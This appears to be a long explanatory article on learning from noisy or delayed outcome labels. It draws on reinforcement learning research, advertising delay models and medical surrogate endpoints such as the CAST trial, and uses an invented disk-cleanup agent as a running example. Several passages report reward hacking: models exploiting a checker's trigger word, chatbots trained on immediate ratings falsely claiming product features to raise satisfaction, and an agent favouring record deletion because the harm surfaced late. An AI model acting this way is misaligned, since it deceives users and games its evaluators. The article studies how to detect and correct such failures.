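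Shao and colleagues reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested box.

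The wrong references were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so it could easily reproduce them. When trained on them, it earned an average reward 149% higher than on correct data. Training made it more confident in errors it already tended to make. An agent that labels its own work could create a log with the same weakness, since it is likely to misjudge the same cases when grading as when acting.

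Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a set of database questions paired with the queries that answer them, and corrected the errors they found in 62% of them. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original tasks than on the corrected ones.

These results limit the claim that structure matters more than rate, because the rate does matter within one kind of error. As the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%, the loss rose from 1.5 to 9.8 points. But the differences between kinds of error are much larger. A checker with one exploitable word led to a loss of 85 points. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. A cleaner comparison is within the arithmetic experiment, where accepting half of all wrong answers at random led to a loss of 3 points.

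J also fails to predict what happens when every reference answer is wrong. Correct answers then never earn a reward and J is negative, so a model should get steadily worse. Zhu and Kang's model instead learned the answer format and improved slightly on its first attempts. The formula assumes that errors depend only on the true result, but these errors depended on the question.

### Correcting for known error rates

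Someone who knows a and b can easily correct for random errors by subtracting a from the logged success rate and dividing by J. In the first version of the example, this gives (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 60% for A and 80% for B.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, introduced the same idea for training a model. What needs correcting there is the loss, a number for how badly the model's prediction fits the result. Let G be the loss if the true result was good and H the loss if it was bad. The learner can see only the label, so it uses these replacements:

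- for a success label, [(1 − a)G − bH] / J
- for a failure label, [(1 − b)H − aG] / J

The replacement, averaged over the label errors, equals G when the result was good and H when it was bad. With enough data, training therefore gives the same result as it would with correct labels. With a at 30% and b at zero, a success label counts as G and a failure label as 1.43H − 0.43G. Logged failures get extra weight because the log records some other failures as successes. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) extends the result to a wider family of losses.

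The price is more chance variation, because everything is divided by J. At a J of 0.2 the variation grows fivefold.

The larger difficulty is knowing the labels' error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them from a sample with correct labels and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) weights each entry by the probability of its label under correct labelling, divided by the label's probability in the noisy data. It leaves open how to learn the probabilities in the noisy data accurately.

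Zhu and Kang gave one correction method the true error rate, but it still did no better than uncorrected training because the errors varied from question to question. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such correction methods against errors that a model can trigger.

This correction can make the comparison more misleading, as the invented example shows. The log shows success rates of 96% for A and 82% for B. If an analyst corrects them using the average false-positive rate of 63%, they become 89% and 51%. A, the worse action, still comes first, and its lead grows from 14 points to 38.

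Using a separate rate for each action would give the right answer, but a small error in a rate can change the result a lot. If the analyst sets A's rate at 85% when it is 90%, A's corrected figure is 73% instead of 60%.

Estimating that rate requires finding A's bad results some other way, which is slow when the results are harms. In the original disk example, finding 50 cases of destroyed records means following up about 1,000 deletions for well over 60 days.

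### Trusting only one of the two labels

Sometimes only one of the two labels is reliable. With a rule-based answer checker, for example, mainly the failures need rechecking. In work that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xu and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the rejected answers, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy for 6% more training time. Cai and colleagues rechecked only about 10% of the rejections this way, which was enough to estimate the false-negative rate and correct for it.

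When a log records harmful actions as successes, its failures may be dependable, but its successes are a mixture of good and bad results. Statisticians would treat the successes as unlabelled and learn from the trusted failures plus this mixture. This is usually called positive-unlabelled learning, where "positive" means the trusted class, even if it consists of failures. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) explains that this method requires knowing the true share of each class instead of an error rate.

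The share of mislabelled results is no easier to find for harms, because different shares can produce the same logged success rate. A logged rate of 72% could equally come from an action that is good 60% of the time with 30% of its bad results mislabelled, one that is good 44% of the time with half of its bad results mislabelled, or one that is good 72% of the time with no errors.

The simplest version of the method also assumes that the trusted failures are typical of all failures. In the invented disk log, the recorded failures are alerts that took too long to clear. A model trained on them would learn to recognise slow fixes but not deletions that destroy records.

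Occasional access to true results can help instead. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty arithmetic checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had stalled, but runs that had collapsed needed a perfect check every second step. Even then, most of the models kept using the trigger alongside correct answers. That was harmless with a word like "Certainly", but if the trigger were a deletion, each use would still do damage.

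## Harms that appear after the entry is closed

In the invented disk example, half of the losses take more than 60 days to surface, so the lack of a complaint about yesterday's deletion is weak evidence that the records are safe. A recent success is better treated as an incomplete observation, because the alert has cleared but a loss could still surface.

### Estimating the harms nobody has reported yet

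Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product a minute later or a month later, and until then the log can't show whether a purchase is still to come. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites Olivier Chapelle's analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of purchases came within an hour and about 13% came from advertisements more than two weeks old.

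Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) therefore models the delay as well as the purchase. Let p be the chance that the event ever happens, and k the rate at which it surfaces if it does. The chance of having seen no event by age t is

1 − p + p exp(−kt).

The first part, 1 − p, is the chance that the event never happens. The second, which shrinks as the entry ages, is the chance that the event will happen but hasn't appeared yet.

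For the invented deletions, p is 5%. If losses surface at a constant rate, a median delay of 60 days gives k = ln 2 / 60, or about 0.0116 per day. The table shows what an analyst would see if they counted each reported loss as heavily as ten successes.

| Age of the deletions (invented figures) | Losses reported per 1,000 | Losses still to surface | Apparent worth per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
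| 1 week | 4 | 46 | 0.94 |
| 30 days | 15 | 35 | 0.83 |
| 60 days | 25 | 25 | 0.73 |
| 180 days | 44 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 1 year | 49 | 1 | 0.49 |

The true value of a deletion is 0.48, and the true value of enlarging the disk is 0.90. Even this careful analyst rates deletion higher until the entries are about 15 days old.

A training set usually contains entries of different ages, but this doesn't help much if they are all recent. Suppose the company retrains its agent on the last 30 days of entries, spread evenly over the month. Only 15% of the eventual losses have appeared, so deletion seems to be worth 0.903, slightly more than enlarging the disk. With 90 days of entries, deletion seems to be worth 0.79 and correctly ranks below enlarging the disk, but it is still heavily overvalued. The overvaluation is worse if the agent has recently started deleting more files, because a larger share of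 its deletions are then new.

In *Display advertising* (2017), Safari, Altman and Loughin point out that treating each entry's current state as final makes the estimated chance of the event too low. An advertiser who does this underrates a good advertisement. In an outcome log, the late event is the harm, so the same mistake makes a dangerous action look safe.

Training only on entries with a confirmed result doesn't work either. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* explains that every response an advertiser receives is a purchase, so the purchase rate among received responses is always 100%. Similarly, every confirmed result in the disk log would be a loss.

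The same paper's method weights each past action by the chance that its result would have shown by now. The 1,000 deletions from the last 30 days then count as 155. They produce about 8 reported losses, and 8 / 155 is about 5%, which is the true rate. Small chance variation could make that 5 reports or 11, giving estimates of 3% or 7%. Both are high enough to rank deletion second.

This correction requires knowing how long losses take to surface. If nobody knows, an analyst can estimate k together with p. An entry whose loss surfaced at age d has the likelihood p × k exp(−kd), and an entry of age t without a loss has the probability in the formula above. The analyst picks the p and k that make the whole log most likely. Safari and colleagues warn that this can give badly biased estimates of the delay when most entries are recent. In the disk example, a week after 1,000 deletions, there would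 be about 4 reported losses if 5% of deletions destroy records and the median delay is 60 days. The number would be about the same if 10% destroy records and the median delay is 120 days, so the analyst needs older entries to tell the two cases apart.

The constant rate is also an assumption. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and that their distribution differs from case to case. They instead estimated the distribution's shape from the data, and predicted purchases better on a real dataset. In the disk example, many of the records might be needed only for an annual audit. Few losses would then appear for months, and a model fitted to data from those months would rate deletion as nearly safe.

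No model of delays can detect harms that nobody ever reports. Here p is the chance that somebody eventually reports a loss, so the true rate of harm is at least p.

### Successes that customers reverse

Chapelle's model assumes that a purchase is final. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and studies refunds on the shopping app Taobao. A refund is much closer to a false success than a late purchase is, because the log records a success that the customer later undoes.

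Luo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a customer would buy a product and keep it. The direct model predicted purchases and kept purchases. The two-stage model predicted the purchase and the refund separately, then multiplied the chance of a purchase by the chance of no refund. Both ranked customers about equally well, but the direct model predicted 24% too many kept purchases and the two-stage model only 4% too many. The researchers explain that the direct model can't distinguish a customer who never bought the product from one who bought it and sent it back.

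The disk log would benefit from the same separation. An alert that didn't clear and a deletion that destroyed records have different causes and surface at different times, so the company could record them in separate fields and leave the second field open.

It is harder to decide how long to leave an entry open. In one analysis, Luo and colleagues followed clicks for six days. They say refunds can come weeks after a purchase, so some of the purchases they counted as kept were probably refunded later.

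### Waiting for better labels

Waiting longer gives more accurate labels but an older training set. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes most work in this field as trying to balance the two. *TWICE* (2026) uses two windows. Its predictor learns from each click after a short wait, while later purchases update only the model of delays. A company could likewise train on deletions a few weeks old and use last year's deletions to estimate how many losses are still to come.

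*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes a measure of how informative an unfinished entry is. The measure is the share of the initial uncertainty (entropy) about the true result that the observations so far have removed. Silence also counts as evidence, because a deletion that nobody has complained about for a year is probably harmless.

In the disk example, the measure is 6% after a week, 23% after 30 days and 41% after 60 days. After 30 days, only 1.5% of the deletions have a confirmed result, so nearly all of the 23% depends on interpreting silence correctly. At that point, 1,000 deletions count as about 230 with fully known results.

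That may be too generous. Gaikwad's proof that a learner can reach this rate covers only a family of cases in which good and bad results are about equally common and the learner already knows how likely each result is given silence. It is an open question whether a learner can reach the rate when one result is rare, as losses are here. Silence can also increase a learner's uncertainty. If most of the quick confirmations concern deletions that went well, the unanswered entries are more uncertain than the average entry was at the start.

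Even so, Gaikwad shows that when the time for collecting data is fixed, a moderate wait for each label can work better than taking labels immediately. Tests on artificial data and Criteo's logs agreed with the theory. Another option is to seek some answers early. The company in the disk example could ask the owners of 200 randomly chosen deleted files whether they still need them. If the owners know, the company would have 200 finished entries within days.

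### Discounting and competing actions

When somebody notices that a record is missing, the agent still has to learn that the deletion caused the loss. Suppose the company now enters a penalty of 10 in the log on the day a loss is discovered. The log is then correct, but an agent trained on it may still prefer deletion.

One reason is discounting, in which reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step between the action and the reward. At 0.99 per step, a harm 500 steps later keeps 0.99^500 of its weight, or about 0.7%. The penalty of 10 shrinks to 0.066, and only 5% of deletions incur it, so deletion appears to be worth 0.977, while enlarging the disk is still worth 0.90.

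With this discount, deletion ranks first whenever losses take more than 182 steps to surface. If the agent handles 20 alerts a day and each is one step, that is about nine days. After 60 days, or 1,200 steps, almost none of the penalty remains.

The company could switch discounting off, but then 1,200 later actions could also be blamed for the loss. The simplest way to judge a deletion is to add up everything that happened afterwards, including the successes and losses from the other alerts, which add far more chance variation than the deletion does. Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time. If each loss counted only against the deletion that caused it, the difference between the two actions would reach twice its standard error after about 110 uses of each, compared with roughly 130,000 uses of each when every use counts everything in the next 1,200 steps.

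Delay also slows the main alternative, temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this method needs to correct its initial errors grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

Older methods often assign blame by recency, as *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes. That is reasonable when effects follow quickly. In the disk example, a rule that reduces blame by 10% for each step back would put 88% of it on the last 20 alerts. These were all handled within a day of the complaint, and none of them was responsible.

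### Moving the penalty back to the action

RUDDER redistributes the reward. It trains a network to predict the total reward of a sequence of actions, then gives each step the change in that prediction as its new reward. The total for the sequence stays the same, so the best policy does too, but the agent no longer has to wait for the reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to repair and sell a brand of watch. Delivery costs come later, but a seller who knows their average can add it to the repair cost straight away. In the disk example, a well-trained predictor would lower its forecast by 0.5 as soon as the agent deletes old files, because 5% of deletions lead to a loss of 10. The deletion would immediately receive its true value of 0.48.

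On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards. But the network can learn only from completed sequences. In the disk example, it would have to train on deletions old enough for their losses to have appeared, so collecting the data would still involve the delay that RUDDER removes from the agent's training.

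The prediction can also change at the wrong step. A complaint about missing records predicts the penalty perfectly, so a network may learn to rely on the complaint and ignore the deletion two months earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem. Later methods divide the reward differently. One gives every step an equal share, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023). If there were 1,200 harmless steps besides the deletion, the deletion would receive less than a thousandth of the penalty.

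### Asking which action the outcome points to

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much more likely it makes each earlier action. They divide the probability of the action given the outcome by the probability that the policy would have chosen it anyway:

relevance = P(action | situation, outcome) / P(action | situation).

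Relevance is above 1 if the action made the outcome more likely, below 1 if the action made the outcome less likely, and 1 if the action had no effect. It doesn't depend on how much time passed between the action and the outcome, so an action taken two months before a loss can receive all the blame.

If the agent in the disk example chooses each action half the time, the relevance of deletion is 1 / 0.5 = 2, because every loss follows a deletion. The relevance of enlarging the disk is 0. Multiplying these values by the average penalty per alert, 0.25, gives the correct penalties of 0.5 for deletion and 0 for enlarging the disk. Unrelated actions in between have a relevance of 1, so they don't affect the comparison.

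The method works only if the log contains varied actions. If the agent always deletes files, the relevance of deletion is 1 / 1 = 1, the same as for an irrelevant action, and the log contains no losses or successes from the alternative. As an agent learns a wrong habit more thoroughly, the company can learn less from its log. Rare harms are also difficult to handle, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning the probabilities in this ratio from limited data as an open question.

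*GraphHCA* (2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents on long tasks without training a separate model of the hindsight probabilities. It assumes that an action always leads to the same next state, and that the state contains everything relevant to later success. An action's relevance is then the chance of success from the new state divided by the chance from the old one, and its credit is the natural logarithm of that ratio. An action that halves the chance of success has a relevance of 0.5 and a credit of −0.69.

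The second assumption would fail in the disk example. If the agent's description of the state lists only the free space and the alert, the description may be the same after deleting files as after enlarging the disk. *GraphHCA* would then give both actions the same credit, however many losses the company had recorded. To distinguish the two actions, the state would have to include which files are gone.

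These learning methods assume that the harm appears in the same sequence as the action, but an operations agent finishes with an alert in minutes, and the complaint arrives weeks later as a separate ticket. If each log entry listed the deleted files, an engineer could search for the missing one and reopen the right entry, even without a learning method.

The penalty also has to last. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) simulated content spreading through a network and found that harmful cascades returned at about their original size once a temporary penalty had decayed.

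### Simulating the consequences before rating

Developers often can't wait months for a label. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues instead simulated the consequences of a chatbot's advice and showed them to the rater before asking for a rating.

The researchers built three settings, in which a chatbot advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons between conversations for each setting.

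The customer's true utility was scored separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

When raters judged the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the hindsight condition, raters learned whether the purchased product met the requirement before they rated the conversation. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

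| Training method and feedback | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Online training, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online training, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Offline training, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline training, ratings after simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A company that compared these chatbots by satisfaction would choose the ones that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B.

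In the experiment with real people, 200 participants shopped for products in ten scenarios, each advised by one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants' immediate ratings were 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Their later ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers would return the product, were 64% and 23%. This is better evidence than the simulated scores because people's immediate ratings did not reveal the difference. But the purchases were imaginary, and the participants learned the consequences within minutes.

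### Whether a poor simulator is good enough

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. To test this, they replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator with Llama-2-7B, the small model they were training. In online training, true utility was 0.12 with the small simulator, compared with 0.18 with the large one and −0.71 with immediate ratings. The small simulator kept more than 90% of the large one's improvement over immediate ratings.

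The disk example gives some support to the argument. A simulator that raises no false alarms needs to predict only 16% of the losses to rank deletion below enlarging the disk. False alarms that are equally common for both actions wouldn't change the ranking.

But the simulator has to predict the right kind of harm. In the shopping task, everyone knew which consequence mattered, and the answer was in a table. A simulator for the disk example would have to predict which old records somebody will need in two months. If it predicts only whether the alert stays off, it will count every deletion as a success, just as the ten-minute label did. A simulator that wrongly predicts trouble whenever the agent enlarges a disk could even make deletion look better by comparison. The experiment shows that a weaker model can simulate a known consequence well enough, but it does not show that such a model can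 discover an unknown one.

Liang and colleagues prove that, as the simulation gets longer, ratings approach those of a rater who sees the entire future. But the proof relies on discounting, which gives later outcomes less weight, so it provides little assurance about a harm that appears after the simulation ends and matters just as much as an early one.

Simulated hindsight can also miss a better alternative. In one failure the team reports, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning another for $770 that also had them. The rater saw only that the purchase met the requirement, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the wasted $180. For an operations log, simulating only the chosen fix would likewise fail to reveal a better one.

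A company that uses a simulator can check it against real losses as they surface. If the simulator predicts losses in 5% of simulated deletions, and half of such losses lead to complaints by day 60, the company should have received about 25 complaints per 1,000 real deletions by then. If it has received 50, the simulator is missing about half of the harm, unless losses are surfacing faster than expected. The company can tell which explanation is right by checking older deletions, whose losses have had more time to surface.

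## Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Drug researchers also have to judge treatments before the results they care about appear, since it can take many years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths. They often use a surrogate outcome instead, a quicker or cheaper measure that stands in for the final result. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of tumour progression as a surrogate for death from cancer.

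A success label in an outcome log is also a surrogate. Medicine is a good place to study how surrogates fail because researchers have sometimes assigned treatments at random and then counted the deaths, whereas hardly anyone runs such trials on the actions in a log.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, though they may not notice them. Doctors in the 1980s had good reason to worry about these beats. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva record *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because of an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm). Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well the heart pumped, as Maloney (1989)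 notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a doctor could confirm this with a portable heart monitor. The drugs therefore seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and some that caused symptoms. Doctors also prescribed them widely for harmless-looking extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

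Nobody had shown that these drugs saved lives. Earlier trials were mostly small, and a pilot study of 500 patients tested whether a larger trial was feasible, not whether the drugs prevented deaths. The larger trial, CAST, began in June 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

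Each patient first tried the drugs openly, to see whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), one did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only these patients, all of them already successes by the surrogate measure, went on to the main comparison. The investigators randomly gave each of them either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

On April 11, 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. The final count, after an average follow-up of ten months, included a few more patients.

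| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rates were 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, which Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* converts to one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 21 such patients on the drugs would have seen, on average, about 1.8 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7. These patients had damaged hearts, so the doctor could easily have blamed two deaths on the disease, while the monitor recordings would have made the drugs look effective.

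Less serious events did not reveal the danger either. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, even though deaths increased. This should worry a supervisor who relies on minor incidents to reveal a dangerous action.

### Why the responders lived longer

Suppression did predict survival. In CAST and its sequel, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group was less likely to have had heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but its risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for these and other differences.

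A hospital that compared patients who responded to the drugs with those who didn't could therefore have concluded that the drugs saved lives, when the patients who responded were at lower risk to begin with. Measuring the drugs' effect on these patients required a comparison with the placebo group. A treatment policy learned from hospital records could make the same mistake.

### How the drugs may have killed

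Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one possible mechanism. A heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity, and the tissue it has just crossed needs a moment to recover before it can respond again. Sometimes a wave travels around a loop and excites the same tissue over and over. This can continue only if the loop is longer than the stretch of tissue that is still recovering:

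length of recovering tissue = speed of the wave × recovery time.

Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical wave that travels through the heart. That shortens the stretch of tissue still recovering behind the wave, so a wave can keep circling in a smaller loop. The same drug could suppress the extra beats that might start an arrhythmia but also help an arrhythmia continue once something else had started it. The mechanism remains uncertain, and Lane and Tinker also mention reduced blood supply to the heart and high drug levels as possible contributors.

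A plausible theory of why one drug had failed did not lead to a safe replacement. If slowing the wave was the problem, a drug that lengthens the recovery time should be safer, because it lengthens the recovering stretch. Another trial tested such a drug, d-sotalol, in similar patients, and stopped early because 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Lengthening the recovery time too far can set off a different arrhythmia, although Lane and Tinker point out that the trial provided little proof that arrhythmias caused the extra deaths.

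Moricizine, the third drug in CAST, had shown no clear excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators continued to test it until 1991. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), more patients died on moricizine than on placebo during the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

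The 14-day result also reveals a gap in the first trial's design. Patients in that trial tried their drugs before the investigators randomised them, during a period with no placebo group. The later comparison with placebo therefore excluded any patient whom a drug had killed in that period.

### Blood pressure in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection makes the blood vessels widen and blood pressure falls dangerously. Doctors count the shock as resolved when the pressure holds without drugs that narrow the vessels. The body's nitric oxide causes much of this widening, so researchers developed 546C88, a drug that blocks its production.

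In a trial of 312 patients, the drug maintained blood pressure while doctors reduced or withdrew the usual drugs. Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, report that the drug significantly improved the resolution of shock at 72 hours. The investigators also saw that patients' hearts pumped less blood and delivered less oxygen, but they found no serious consequences.

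The larger trial counted deaths. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004) reports that 259 of 439 patients on the drug (59%) died within 28 days, compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%), or about one extra death for every ten patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from heart and circulation problems.

The surrogate could miss this because blood pressure is roughly blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If a drug raises resistance by 25% and flow drops by 20%, the pressure stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), but the organs get a fifth less blood. The protocol made this more likely, because doctors raised the dose until the pressure reached its target, up to a fixed maximum. The early trial also measured flow, so its data contained the warning, but its definition of success didn't include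 flow.

### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

Torcetrapib seemed to have even better support, because it improved two surrogates at once. It blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in which 15,067 patients received either torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug or the standard drug alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL ("good") cholesterol rose by 72% and their LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 25%.

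The death rate was nonetheless 58% higher than with the standard drug alone, and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. Allowing for chance, the true increase in deaths could be anywhere from 14% to 119%, so it is much more certain that deaths rose than by how much.

The drug had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which seemed the obvious cause of the deaths, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Torcetrapib also increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and deaths were more common among patients with larger falls in potassium. Barter and colleagues concluded that the drug had unintended effects, but they couldn't rule out that the intended effect was itself harmful.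 A company in this position would know that an action was dangerous but not which additional measurement would have revealed the danger.

### Rosiglitazone and blood sugar

The evidence about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, is more mixed. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, recount that US and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar in short trials. But diabetes patients also need protection from heart disease, and those trials could provide little evidence about that.

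In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack with rosiglitazone. *Thiazolidinediones* (Lebovitz, 2019) describes another 2007 analysis, of 14,291 patients in four trials, that found a similar increase in heart attacks and twice the risk of heart failure, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths. An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased cardiovascular risk, and then 22 to 1 that it should stay on the market.

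The RECORD trial followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, patients taking rosiglitazone were about as likely to be hospitalized or die from cardiovascular disease as those on other diabetes drugs (a hazard ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference). The ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase. Heart failure was more common with rosiglitazone, which makes the body retain fluid and so strains the heart however well the drug controls blood sugar.

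Regulators disagreed about rosiglitazone. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* notes that the drug left the European market, while the United States only restricted it. The FDA (2015) then removed its last special restrictions after deciding that the data did not show more heart attacks than with the standard drugs. A 2020 reanalysis, summarised in Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, again found a higher cardiovascular risk, especially of heart failure, but its evidence on heart attacks varied with the data included.

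Lebovitz thinks regulators greatly exaggerated the danger and that doctors should use this class of drugs more. He may be right about heart attacks, but the evidence that these drugs raise the risk of heart failure is consistent. Rosiglitazone is a good example of a correct label that was too narrow, but twenty years of trials have not fully settled whether it did more harm than good.

### The Prentice criterion

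In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. Its central condition is that once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome:

P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate).

To check whether a surrogate carries the treatment's whole effect, an analyst first predicts the true outcome from the treatment alone, then adds the surrogate to the model. If the surrogate does carry the whole effect, the treatment's coefficient should drop to zero.

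The invented disk example fails this test. Deleting old files clears the alert in time in 98% of cases, and enlarging the disk does so in 90%. A cleared alert counts as 1, and 10 is subtracted for each of the 5% of deletions that destroy records.

| Average worth per use (invented figures) | Delete old files | Enlarge the disk |
|---|---|---|
| When the alert clears in time | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| When it doesn't | −0.50 | 0 |
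| Overall | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Even when the alert has cleared, the agent's choice of action still matters a great deal. The criterion would require the two actions to be worth the same in each of the first two rows, though their overall worth could still differ because one action may clear more alerts.

An analyst needs the true outcomes to run this test, so they can't use it on a log that contains only labels. The test can also pass a bad surrogate or fail a good one. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable at the start, but the surrogate is measured later. Patients who reach a good surrogate value with the drug may differ from those who reach it without the drug, so comparing them is no longer a fair experiment.

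### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better true outcomes, yet makes the true outcome worse. Encainide and flecainide are the standard example.

The disk example has all three features. Deletion clears more alerts than enlarging the disk does. In a log that contains each action equally often, cases where the alert cleared are worth 0.74 on average and the others −0.08, so clearing is a strong sign of a good result. Yet deletion is worth 0.42 less than enlarging the disk, because it gains 0.08 by clearing more alerts but loses 0.50 by destroying records.

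Statisticians often grade a surrogate by trying to estimate what share of a treatment's effect passes through it. With the two numbers above, that share would be 0.08 / −0.42, or −19%, which has no sensible meaning.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations in which the paradox can occur. In the disk example, the treatment's direct effect works against its effect through the surrogate. Rosiglitazone causes this kind of harm by making patients retain fluid, whether or not the harm outweighs the drug's benefits.

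The paradox can also occur when something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. A badly damaged heart may produce more extra beats and also be more likely to stop. If so, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. This could explain why suppression did no good in CAST. It can't by itself explain the additional deaths, so the drugs must also have done some harm.

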